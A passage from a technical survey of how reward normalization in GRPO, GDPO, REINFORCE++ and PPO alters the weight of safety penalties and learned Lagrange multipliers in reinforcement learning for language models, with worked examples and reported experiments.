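where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ by 100, and the factor cancels. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that training is then insensitive to the overall scale of the rewards. They give two exceptions. If the loss contains a KL penalty, larger rewards outweigh it. And if $\epsilon$ is large compared with the gradients, smaller rewards produce smaller updates. PyTorch sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ by default, but some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$.

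This insensitivity applies only to a factor that multiplies everything. Changing rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 makes no difference, but changing them to 0, 49 and 100 does. Multiplying both the task reward and the penalty by 10 leaves training unchanged, but multiplying $\lambda$ alone by 10 changes the direction of the gradient, which AdamW cannot undo. Ge and colleagues point out that AdamW also cannot fully absorb a factor that changes from one update to the next, because its averages span many updates.

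AdamW also applies the same scaling to every prompt in the batch, so the gradient from a tiny penalty in a group with tied task rewards stays tiny relative to gradients from groups where some responses succeed and others fail. GRPO's division rescales each group separately, which enlarges the tiny penalty to the same scale as the reward differences in other groups.

If safety is the only reward in the whole run, though, $\lambda$ just scales the total reward. Without a KL penalty, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 would then change almost nothing, with or without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

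## Normalizing each term separately and learning the penalty weight

A trainer can stop the task reward from changing a penalty's effective weight by normalizing the two separately before adding them. Some methods also adjust the penalty weight during training until violations fall to a rate the developer chose. Both changes help in experiments, but separate normalization introduces its own distortions and can even reward a violation that normalizing the combined reward would punish.

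### Changing the order of operations

In the normalize-then-sum order, the trainer works through each group in three steps:

1. It subtracts the group's mean task reward from each $R_i$ and divides by the standard deviation of the task reward alone.
2. It does the same with the costs, using their own mean and standard deviation.
3. It multiplies the normalized cost by $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the normalized task reward.

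$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

The effective weight is now $\lambda$ in every group where the cost varies. In the running example, the first of four responses breaks the rule and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Task rewards | Penalty's contribution to the violator, sum then normalize | Penalty's contribution, normalize then sum | Violator's advantage, normalize then sum |
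|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | −0.90 | −0.87 | +0.13 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | −0.08 | −0.87 | +0.13 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The biggest improvement is in the last row, where the task rewards tie. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 now reduces the penalty's contribution to −0.087, whereas under the old order it would have stayed at −1.73.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Each response totals 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals if order doesn't matter. The paper's numbers use the sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 where the population version would give ±1.

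| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 2) | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

GRPO maps the six combinations to two distinct sets of advantages, while GDPO maps them to three. Under GDPO, a response that scores higher on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that scores higher on only one. GDPO then normalizes the summed advantages over the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Some runs without this step failed to converge.

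Liu, Dong and colleagues also argue that GDPO produces a signal in some groups where all the totals are equal, but their example fails when the two rewards have equal weights. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and sum to zero. If the first reward is for solving the task and the second is for staying safe, GDPO gives no preference between the two unsafe solutions and the safe refusal.

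Whether equal totals should produce different advantages is also debatable. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that once GRPO has summed several continuous rewards, it can't distinguish between combinations with the same total, and they treat this as a defect. But a developer who sets $\lambda = 0.5$ may mean that one violation should offset half a point of task reward, in which case two responses with equal totals are equally good.

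### How well separate normalization works

Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. These are the averages of five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
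| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows the risk of only switching off the division. The format reward had a sixth of the range of the correctness reward, so it probably counted for little in most groups. With division, it would at least have counted fully in groups where the correctness scores tied. That may explain why the model without division never learned the format, but not why it lost the little it had known. A larger weight on the format reward alone might have fixed the problem.

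On mathematics, the two rewards were for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, where GDPO reached 29.4% and GRPO 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO only avoided most of the accuracy loss that GRPO caused while shortening the answers.

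A coding experiment added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO models' share of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points lower, and their share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower.

Ye and colleagues found a larger effect in image captioning, with three continuous rewards for accuracy, completeness and style. On a benchmark of caption accuracy and coverage, normalizing each reward separately raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 43.3 to 52.0, while summing the rewards before normalizing lowered it to 38.0.

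*MO-GRPO* proposed a similar correction a few months before GDPO. It rescales each reward according to its variance so that all rewards contribute evenly, and it outperformed GRPO on bandit problems, translation and instruction following. The developer no longer has to tune the scales by hand. But developers rarely want a safety term to count exactly as much as a formatting rule, so they still have to choose $\lambda$.

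Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, arrived at the same method while training models to identify plants, cars and pets. They argue that the format reward quickly reaches its maximum and then dominates the total. It can dominate the logged total, but it cancels out of the advantages once every response in a group earns it.

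### Choosing a violation rate instead of a weight

Few developers have a reason to prefer $\lambda = 0.5$ to $\lambda = 0.7$. It is easier to say that at most 5% of responses may break a rule. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such a threshold, $d$, and looks for the policy with the highest task reward whose average cost stays below it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

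The usual way to solve this is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda(C - d)\big]$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as $R - \lambda(C - d)$, which expands to $R - \lambda C + \lambda d$. The threshold term $\lambda d$ is the same for every response to every prompt, so it drops out of the policy update just as a constant penalty does, even though the original form makes the threshold look like part of each response's reward.

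The threshold therefore acts only through the multiplier. After each batch, the trainer compares the average cost $\hat{C}$ with the threshold and adjusts the weight, using a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

If 25% of responses violate and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.52. It keeps rising until violations fall to 5%, and shrinks if they fall further.

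The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the average cost, but the policy update depends only on differences within a group. A group in which every response is unsafe therefore raises $\lambda$ without contributing any penalty gradient. If violations are concentrated in such groups, $\lambda$ can rise for a long time without reducing those violations, while increasingly discouraging violations on prompts where some responses were already safe.

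*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this approach to language models before GRPO existed. It uses PPO, estimates one advantage for helpfulness and another for harm, and keeps a moving average of the harm scores for updating the multiplier. The loss function in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) shows how the two advantages combine. Leaving out clipping, the result is

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the task reward and harm each have 50% of the weight, and at $\lambda = 9$ harm has 90%. Raising $\lambda$ weakens the task reward, but by a known amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also take images as input, adjusts the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive.

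### How one multiplier changes every other weight

GRPO's division makes a learned weight harder to control. Suppose the reward is $r = R - \lambda_1 C_1 - \lambda_2 C_2$, with one penalty for leaking a secret and another for rudeness. If the trainer sums first, every term has the divisor $\sigma_r$, which depends on both multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* derives how the divisor changes with one of them:

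$$\frac{\partial \sigma_r}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, C_k)}{\sigma_r}$$

If responses that break rule $k$ tend to have low totals, the covariance is negative, and raising $\lambda_k$ increases the divisor and weakens every other term. If these responses tend to have high totals despite the penalty, raising $\lambda_k$ decreases the divisor and strengthens the other terms.

For example, suppose the task rewards are $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, the first response contains a leak, the third is rude, and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. When $\lambda_1$ is also 0.5, the divisor is 0.56 and the rudeness penalty contributes −0.67 to the rude response. If $\lambda_1$ rises to 4, the divisor grows to 1.47 and the contribution shrinks to −0.25. The rudeness penalty and the task reward both lose 62% of their strength in this group, even though $\lambda_2$ hasn't changed. In groups without a leak, neither loses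 strength. As a result, the model learns less about politeness and correctness from the prompts on which it leaks.

The paper's method, Constrained GRPO, normalizes each term separately before applying the multipliers, so the spread of rewards in a group no longer affects the weights. It also forces all the weights, including the task reward's, to add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't preserve the original constrained objective exactly.

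### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld, a car and a mathematics test

The paper, published in February 2026, first tests the method on a simulated agent that must reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent's battery runs down unless it stops to recharge. Stepping on lava and having a low battery were each allowed a cost rate of 1%. When the terms were summed before being normalized, both rates dropped almost to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. Normalizing each term separately let the rates rise toward the 1% limit, and results varied less between runs.

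The agent gave up some of its success at reaching the goal to get its rate below the limit. Experiments with fixed weights showed the same pattern. When the trainer summed the terms before normalizing, a lava weight of 0.01 kept the agent away from lava almost completely. The goal reward is sparse, so many groups probably had tied goal rewards, and in those groups the division in normalization cancels the lava weight. Normalizing each term separately let the weight control lava avoidance gradually.

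The second test used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four seconds of driving, and the constraints required 99% compliance with rules against causing collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The benchmark multiplies the scores for these rules by measures of progress and comfort, so a single violation makes the overall score zero. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car has to recover from a poor starting position.

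| Method | Stayed in drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as the reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, sum then normalize | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, normalize then sum | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
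| Constrained GRPO, sum then normalize | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize then sum | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Most of the improvement over fixed weights came from the learned multipliers. They raised the stage 1 score by about 0.3 whether the terms were normalized before or after summing, while normalizing them separately added 0.03 on stage 1 and 0.08 on stage 2. In the run that summed first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight on progress fell almost to zero. Even so, progress kept improving and compliance stayed below target.

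Training directly on the overall score made the model worse. The score is zero after any violation, so a plan that goes slightly off the road gets the same reward as one that causes a crash.

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO with learned multipliers and uses a critic with a separate output for each reward and constraint. It won stage 2 and had the fewest collisions in both stages. No method reached the required 99% for the drivable area.

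The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The main objective was short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. The correctness thresholds were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
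|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, sum then normalize | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize then sum | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

Normalizing each term separately gave higher correctness than summing first at every model size, by 16 points for the largest model. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate at that size, and the other GRPO-based methods gave much shorter answers. With the smallest model, GDPO also produced valid whole numbers more often than Constrained GRPO. GDPO normalizes separately too but lacks a multiplier that rises when correctness is too low, so the comparison with it is weak evidence about normalization. The models met their correctness thresholds on the training problems but fell short of them on the test.

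### A test on harmful requests

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested learned multipliers by training a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests, some of them hidden in images, while answering harmless ones. The budgets allowed 10% harmful answers and 10% refusals of harmless requests.

On harmful prompts, the base reward was already $1 - p$, where $p$ is a scorer's probability that the response gives harmful help. The constraint subtracts another $\lambda p$, so the total is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1 + \lambda$, and the multiplier has no effect on the advantages at all. In Han's runs, it climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. These are the shares of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs:

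| How the trainer computes advantages | No multiplier | Multiplier, raw scores | Multiplier, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rewards, divide by standard deviation | 8.9% | | |
| Normalize separately, then sum | | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Sum rewards, subtract the mean only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

With a multiplier, the first method gave 10.2%, no better than without one.

The correction in the last column matters because an error shared by every score cancels from the advantages but still shifts the average score, which the multiplier compares with the budget. Han's scorer ranked harmful responses well but overstated the probability of refusal by 0.16 on average. The model refused only 2% of harmless requests, but the average score was 0.18, well above the budget of 0.10. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the constraint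 on harm. Han corrected the scores with a mapping fitted to 200 human-style labels from an AI judge for each question.

Cost models trained only on comparisons within prompts have the same problem, because their absolute level is arbitrary.

Han's method also raised the refusal rate on 100 held-out harmless requests from 1.3% to 4.0%, although the rate stayed at 2% or below on a larger set of 400. Han trained only on harmful prompts for which the original model gave both harmful and harmless answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on prompts for which every response is harmful.

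Learning the weight doesn't always matter much. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms to avoid obstacles, with separate normalization and a learned multiplier. On one task, keeping the weight fixed lowered the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision only from 48% to 46%. The starting weight mattered far more, with shares of 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the multiplier to make up for a poor start.

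### New distortions

A term that has the same value for every response in the group produces no gradient even when it is normalized separately, because its difference from its own mean is still zero.

Normalizing the penalty separately removes information about severity whatever the task rewards are, whereas dividing the total by its standard deviation removes it only to the extent that the penalty dominates the reward differences in the group. If one response in a group of eight breaks the rule, its normalized penalty is −2.65 at $\lambda = 1$, whether the cost is 0.1 or 9.

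Normalizing each term separately also amplifies classifier noise. With the earlier costs of 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80, task rewards of $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the noise changes the first response's advantage by −0.01 if the trainer sums first and by −0.71 if it normalizes separately, which is about 70 times as large. The small constant in the divisor prevents this only if the noise is even smaller than the constant. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on it to stabilize rewards that hardly vary in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. Their models were on average about 2% more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO.

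Rare labelling errors are a particular risk. If one of eight clean responses is wrongly flagged, it gets −2.65 after normalization, while each violator gets only −1 in a group where half the responses really violate. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for normalized gradients, that the lowest possible noise variance is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal. For a binary cost, this minimum is about 25 times as high at a violation rate of 1% as at 50%.

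The most serious distortion comes from the task reward. Suppose four responses are almost equally good, with task rewards of $(0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50)$, and the first one breaks the rule. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is 25 times the gain in task reward, and normalizing the summed reward gives the violator an advantage of −1.73. Normalizing each term separately puts the violator's task reward 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and subtracts only 0.87 for the violation. The resulting advantage is +0.87, so training encourages the violation. To prevent this, $\lambda$ has to exceed 1. A developer who switches to separate normalization can't keep the old coefficient, because $\lambda$ now compares standard deviations instead of points of reward.

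### When one objective is much easier than another

Even with separate normalization, a model may learn an easy objective first at the expense of a harder one. In the GDPO experiments on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Lowering the weight of the length reward barely changed how closely the model kept to the length limit, because even a small weight is enough for a model to learn an easy objective.

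Liu, Dong and colleagues' solution is to condition the easy reward on the hard one, so that a short answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. They compared the two designs on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Before training, it averaged 68.0% accuracy on five benchmarks, and 54.2% of its answers were too long. The table shows the results after training with GDPO:

| Weight of length reward | Too long, ordinary reward | Accuracy | Too long, conditioned reward | Accuracy |
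|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 68.8% | 4.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 68.7% | 12.1% | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 68.6% | 12.3% | 70.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 69.3% | 13.8% | 71.2% |

Conditioning raised accuracy at every weight and made the weight more effective. The model also wrote more overlong answers, which a developer who puts correctness first would accept.

In safety training, refusal is often the easy objective. Conditioning a safety reward on solving the task would stop a model from earning it by refusing everything. This could work for harmless requests, but for harmful ones it would withhold the reward from the responses the developer wants. For harmful requests, the task reward should depend on safety instead. In the running example, the conditioned task rewards are $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, so the unsafe solution earns no more than a failure, and its advantage is negative without having to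 choose $\lambda$. But if all four responses are unsafe, they all earn zero, and the group loses its task signal as well as its safety signal.

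## Whitening across the batch and learned critics

GRPO's distortions come from a divisor computed on a few responses. Whitening instead computes the statistics over the whole batch, often a thousand responses or more, which stops a single group with tied task rewards from inflating a tiny penalty. But unrelated prompts then share a divisor, and sometimes a mean, so a penalty on some of them can change the advantages on all the others.

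### One mean and one deviation for every prompt

The basic method of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, needs neither a critic nor groups, and works with one response per prompt. It subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(r)}$$

A constant penalty cancels exactly, because it lowers every reward and the mean by the same amount. A per-prompt penalty doesn't. Suppose half the prompts carry a flat charge of 5, and the model solves every task half the time, for a reward of 1. The task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the charge has one of 2.5. The two are independent, so the batch deviation is

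$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 2.55$$

The table gives the resulting advantages, along with those from two methods that subtract the group mean first:

| Method | No charge, solved | No charge, failed | Charged, solved | Charged, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean, batch deviation | +1.18 | +0.78 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| Group mean, deviation of raw rewards | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Group mean, deviation of centred rewards | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

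In the first row, training reinforces failures on the uncharged prompts and discourages correct solutions on the charged ones. The gap between solving and failing is 0.39, about a fifth of the 2 it would be without the charge. The effect of the ±0.98 offsets on the gradient averages to zero by the score-function identity, so the charge adds only noise, five times the size of the task signal. If a single logit controlled the chance of solving every task, the trainer would need to average over 25 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. AdamW can't restore the signal, because the noise also enters its running average of squared gradients and keeps the steps small.

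The divisor also depends on which prompts land in the batch. Suppose 10% of prompts carry the charge and the trainer whitens over minibatches of eight responses to different prompts. Then 43% of minibatches contain no charged prompt, and their standard deviation is about 0.5. A single charged prompt raises it to about 1.7, which cuts the weight of every task reward and safety penalty in that minibatch by a factor of about 3.5.

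Batch whitening handles penalties on individual violations better because it preserves their relative severity. A penalty of 9 still lowers the reward 90 times as much as a penalty of 0.1 in the same batch. But rare, severe penalties weaken every other reward signal in the batch. If 1% of responses receive a penalty of 10, the batch's standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.11, and the task reward loses more than half its weight.

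Groups in which every response is unsafe also get a nonzero advantage from the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a violation rate of 20% across the batch, the penalty contributes about −0.74 to each response in such a group. This doesn't make the signal stronger on average, because if the model always violates on that prompt, the penalty is in effect a constant for the prompt and its average gradient is zero. A penalty shared by a whole group also survives, with weight 1, because the batch mean hardly depends on any one group, whereas subtracting a group mean would cancel it.

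### Subtracting the group mean first

For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend a second version that samples several responses per prompt, subtracts each group's mean, and then whitens the centred rewards over the batch. The subtraction removes both constant and per-prompt penalties before the trainer computes the standard deviation, so the last row of the table has the same advantages as a run without the penalty.

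This order also fixes the problem with the tied group from the running example, in which all four responses solve the task and the first breaks the rule. If, in most other groups, half the responses solve the task and none break the rule, the batch standard deviation stays near 0.5. The violating response then gets an advantage of −0.75 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and −0.075 at $\lambda = 0.05$, whereas GRPO would give it −1.73 in both cases. But as under GRPO, a penalty shared by the whole group cancels, so a group in which every response breaks the rule gets no penalty gradient.

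The middle row of the table shows a version that is easy to confuse with this one. According to Swift's *REINFORCE++*, a guide to another open-source trainer, setting `scale_rewards` to `batch` under GRPO subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the original rewards. Subtracting the mean removes the penalty from the numerator, but the penalty still inflates the divisor. Swift's separate `reinforce_plus_plus` option divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards instead.

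The fivefold shrinkage in the middle row does harm mainly because the share of charged prompts varies between batches, which gives batches with few charged prompts more influence than batches with many. If the share were constant, AdamW would compensate for the shrinkage.

Sampling a single response per prompt restores the penalty. verl gives groups of one a baseline of zero, so its version of the two-step method reduces to subtracting the batch mean.

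### Experiments with batch normalization

The comparisons come mostly from mathematics, and none includes a safety penalty. On mathematics problems that require writing Python code, Hu and colleagues' two-step version averaged 24.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. When they trained on only 30 competition problems, GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the following year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. In general chat training with a learned reward model, the single-response version scored 46.7 and GRPO with four responses scored 46.8.

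GRPO's advantages can't explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal, because the numerator shrinks along with the divisor. Trivial differences in reward therefore count as much as large ones, but no more. Hu and colleagues argue that the advantages do explode in this case.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of normalizing rewards on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation worked better than using the group's mean and standard deviation. Removing the division helped on easy problems, where most rewards in a group agree, and made little difference on hard ones.

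Whitening rewards of 0 and 1 by the batch mean and standard deviation often led to collapse when the batch was skewed toward one outcome, but whitening worked with rewards of −1 and 1. The formula can't explain this difference, because replacing $r$ with $2r - 1$ doubles both the centred reward and the deviation, which leaves the advantages identical. The cause must be elsewhere in the training code or in variation between runs. Hu and colleagues also advise using −1 and 1 with their basic method. That method includes a KL penalty in the reward before whitening, so doubling the task reward's range does change its weight relative to the penalty.

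### Whitening the reward of every token

PPO assigns a reward to each token. It usually adds the score for the whole response at the last token and applies a small KL penalty at every token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the code behind Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments at OpenAI. That code whitens all the token rewards in a minibatch together before it computes advantages.

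Subtracting a mean at this point creates a length incentive. If $m$ is the mean reward per token, a response of $T$ tokens with total reward $R$ ends up with

$$R - mT$$

A positive $m$ acts like the constant per-token penalty described earlier, and a negative one rewards length. Suppose two responses have 100 and 300 tokens, and each receives a penalty of 1 at its last token. The mean over all 400 tokens is $-2/400 = -0.005$. Subtracting it from every token leaves the short response with a total of −0.5 and the long one with +0.5, so the equal penalties now favor the longer response.

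The `shift_mean` option controls this step. According to verl's documentation, the output has zero mean when the option is true (the default), and the function adds the original mean back when it is false. OpenAI's code sets it to false for rewards and true for advantages. The explanatory text in Hugging Face's article reverses the two settings, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) repeats the error, but the code in both is clear.

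Adding the mean back removes less of the length incentive than the option's name suggests. The function subtracts $m$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and then adds $m$ without dividing it. A token with reward $r$ therefore receives

$$\frac{r - m}{\sigma} + m = \frac{r}{\sigma} - \frac{m}{\sigma}(1 - \sigma)$$

The last term is the same for every token, including tokens whose original reward was zero, and it disappears only if $\sigma = 1$. Because most token rewards are close to zero, $\sigma$ is usually small. In the example it is 0.07, so restoring the mean removes only 7% of the incentive:

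| Treatment of token rewards | Total, 100 tokens | Total, 300 tokens | Advantage of the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whiten, `shift_mean` true | −7.1 | +7.1 | 14.2 |
| Whiten, `shift_mean` false | −7.6 | +5.6 | 13.2 |
| Divide by the deviation only | −14.2 | −14.2 | 0 |

A per-prompt penalty creates the same incentive for longer responses, even on prompts without the penalty. In the earlier example, where half the prompts carry a penalty of 5, the average reward per response is −2. If responses average 200 tokens, subtracting the mean adds 0.01 per token, so 100 extra tokens add as much reward as solving the task. With `shift_mean` set to false, they add about three quarters as much as solving the task. A penalty on individual violations keeps its full size relative to the task reward, but it also lowers the mean, which slightly increases the bonus for length.

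OpenAI's original experiments avoided the problem because every sampled response had the same number of tokens, so the offset added the same total to each. Later projects usually let the model end its own responses, so their lengths vary. *The N+ Implementation Details*, a reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarizing posts, lists reward whitening as optional.

Subtracting a mean from the advantages creates no such incentive, because the offset to each advantage applies only to its own token and its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Small offsets to rewards add up over a response because each reward counts toward the advantages of all earlier tokens.

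Centring can also help when a reward model scores every part of a response. If each segment earns 0.3 on average, the model can raise its total reward by writing more segments, and subtracting 0.3 from each one removes that incentive. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) uses a different mean and standard deviation for each position, because opening phrases such as greetings tend to earn less than later segments.

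### Normalizing the reward model once

Ziegler and colleagues also normalized the reward model before training the policy. Their code scores responses sampled from the original language model, measures the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of those scores, and fixes the transformation

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

These two numbers stay the same throughout PPO, as *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) explains, so the weight of a penalty doesn't depend on the other samples in the batch. If the code adds the penalty after the transformation, all three kinds reach the next baseline unchanged, and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 means half a standard deviation of the original model's scores. If the penalty is already part of the score, the transformation removes the average of a constant or per-prompt penalty and rescales the rest by a fixed factor.

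Measuring the penalty in units of $\sigma_0$ can still be misleading. A reward model trained on pairs of responses adds an arbitrary offset to its scores for each prompt, and differences between these offsets count toward $\sigma_0$. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2.5 and the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalization, the standard deviation for a single prompt is only about 0.2, so a penalty of 0.5 outweighs most of the differences in quality that the reward model can detect.

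The same experiments also applied a real penalty to individual responses. If a continuation had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24, the code replaced its score with −1, which is one standard deviation below the original model's average. Because the −1 replaces the score instead of being subtracted from it, a continuation that would have scored −2 gains a point by breaking the rule. If the original scores were roughly normal, about 16% of them were below −1. As training raises the scores of acceptable continuations, the fixed −1 becomes a stronger deterrent.

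Many later implementations instead normalize the rewards of newly sampled responses before subtracting the KL penalty. Including a per-prompt penalty in those rewards then shrinks the task and safety terms relative to the KL penalty.

### How a critic absorbs a penalty

PPO's critic can learn a separate baseline for every prompt and every point in a response. If every response to a prompt receives a penalty of 5, a well-trained critic lowers its prediction by 5 at every token, and the advantages are the same as without the penalty. This does no harm because a penalty that depends only on the prompt contributes nothing to the average gradient, so subtracting it only removes noise.

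However, the critic has to be able to recognize the charged prompts. If the charge depends on a risk label that isn't in the text, the critic can predict only the average charge of 2.5, and offsets of ±2.5 remain.

The critic can predict only part of a violation penalty, and subtracting that part leaves the signal that training needs. Take the earlier two-outcome example, with a violation rate of 20% and a penalty of 1, and suppose a single token decides the outcome. Before that token, the critic predicts −0.2, so the token gets an advantage of −0.8 if it leads to a violation and +0.2 if it doesn't. The average push is still −0.16, the same as without a critic. After a violating token, the critic predicts −1, so the later tokens that carry out the violation get no further penalty.

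Implementations usually whiten the advantages next. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes a version of PPO that does this over each minibatch separately. If the critic already predicts a per-prompt penalty, that penalty no longer inflates the standard deviation used in whitening. verl computes the critic's training targets before whitening, so the critic learns the penalty at its original size.

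### When the critic lags behind

A critic's predictions don't at first account for a newly added penalty. Lambert notes that practitioners usually initialize the critic from the reward model, which was trained without the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues initialized theirs to predict zero everywhere, which suited rewards normalized to a mean of zero but would be off by 5 on a prompt with a new penalty of 5.

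Until the critic learns to predict the penalty, it appears in the advantages. If each advantage used the full remaining reward, every token of every response to a penalized prompt would get an extra −5. The effect of this shift on the gradient averages to zero over fresh samples, but the shift is ten times the task reward's standard deviation in the earlier example. Whitening therefore temporarily shrinks the other signals about fivefold, as in REINFORCE++.

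Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way of blending in the critic's later predictions, turns the lag into a bias. GAE has a parameter usually called $\lambda$, written $\kappa$ here to avoid confusion with the penalty weight. Without discounting, it computes

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \kappa^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic underestimates the penalty by the same amount at every token, the error cancels between neighbouring predictions and remains only at the end, where the penalty arrives. The advantage of a token $k$ places before the end therefore changes by $-5\kappa^k$. With $\kappa = 0.95$, the change is −5 for the last token, −1.8 for the token 20 places earlier, and −0.03 for the token 100 places earlier.

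Ending a response triggers the penalty immediately, while continuing delays it and shrinks its share of the current token's advantage. A flat penalty, which should have no effect on average, therefore trains the model to write longer responses. This bias fades as the critic learns to predict the penalty.

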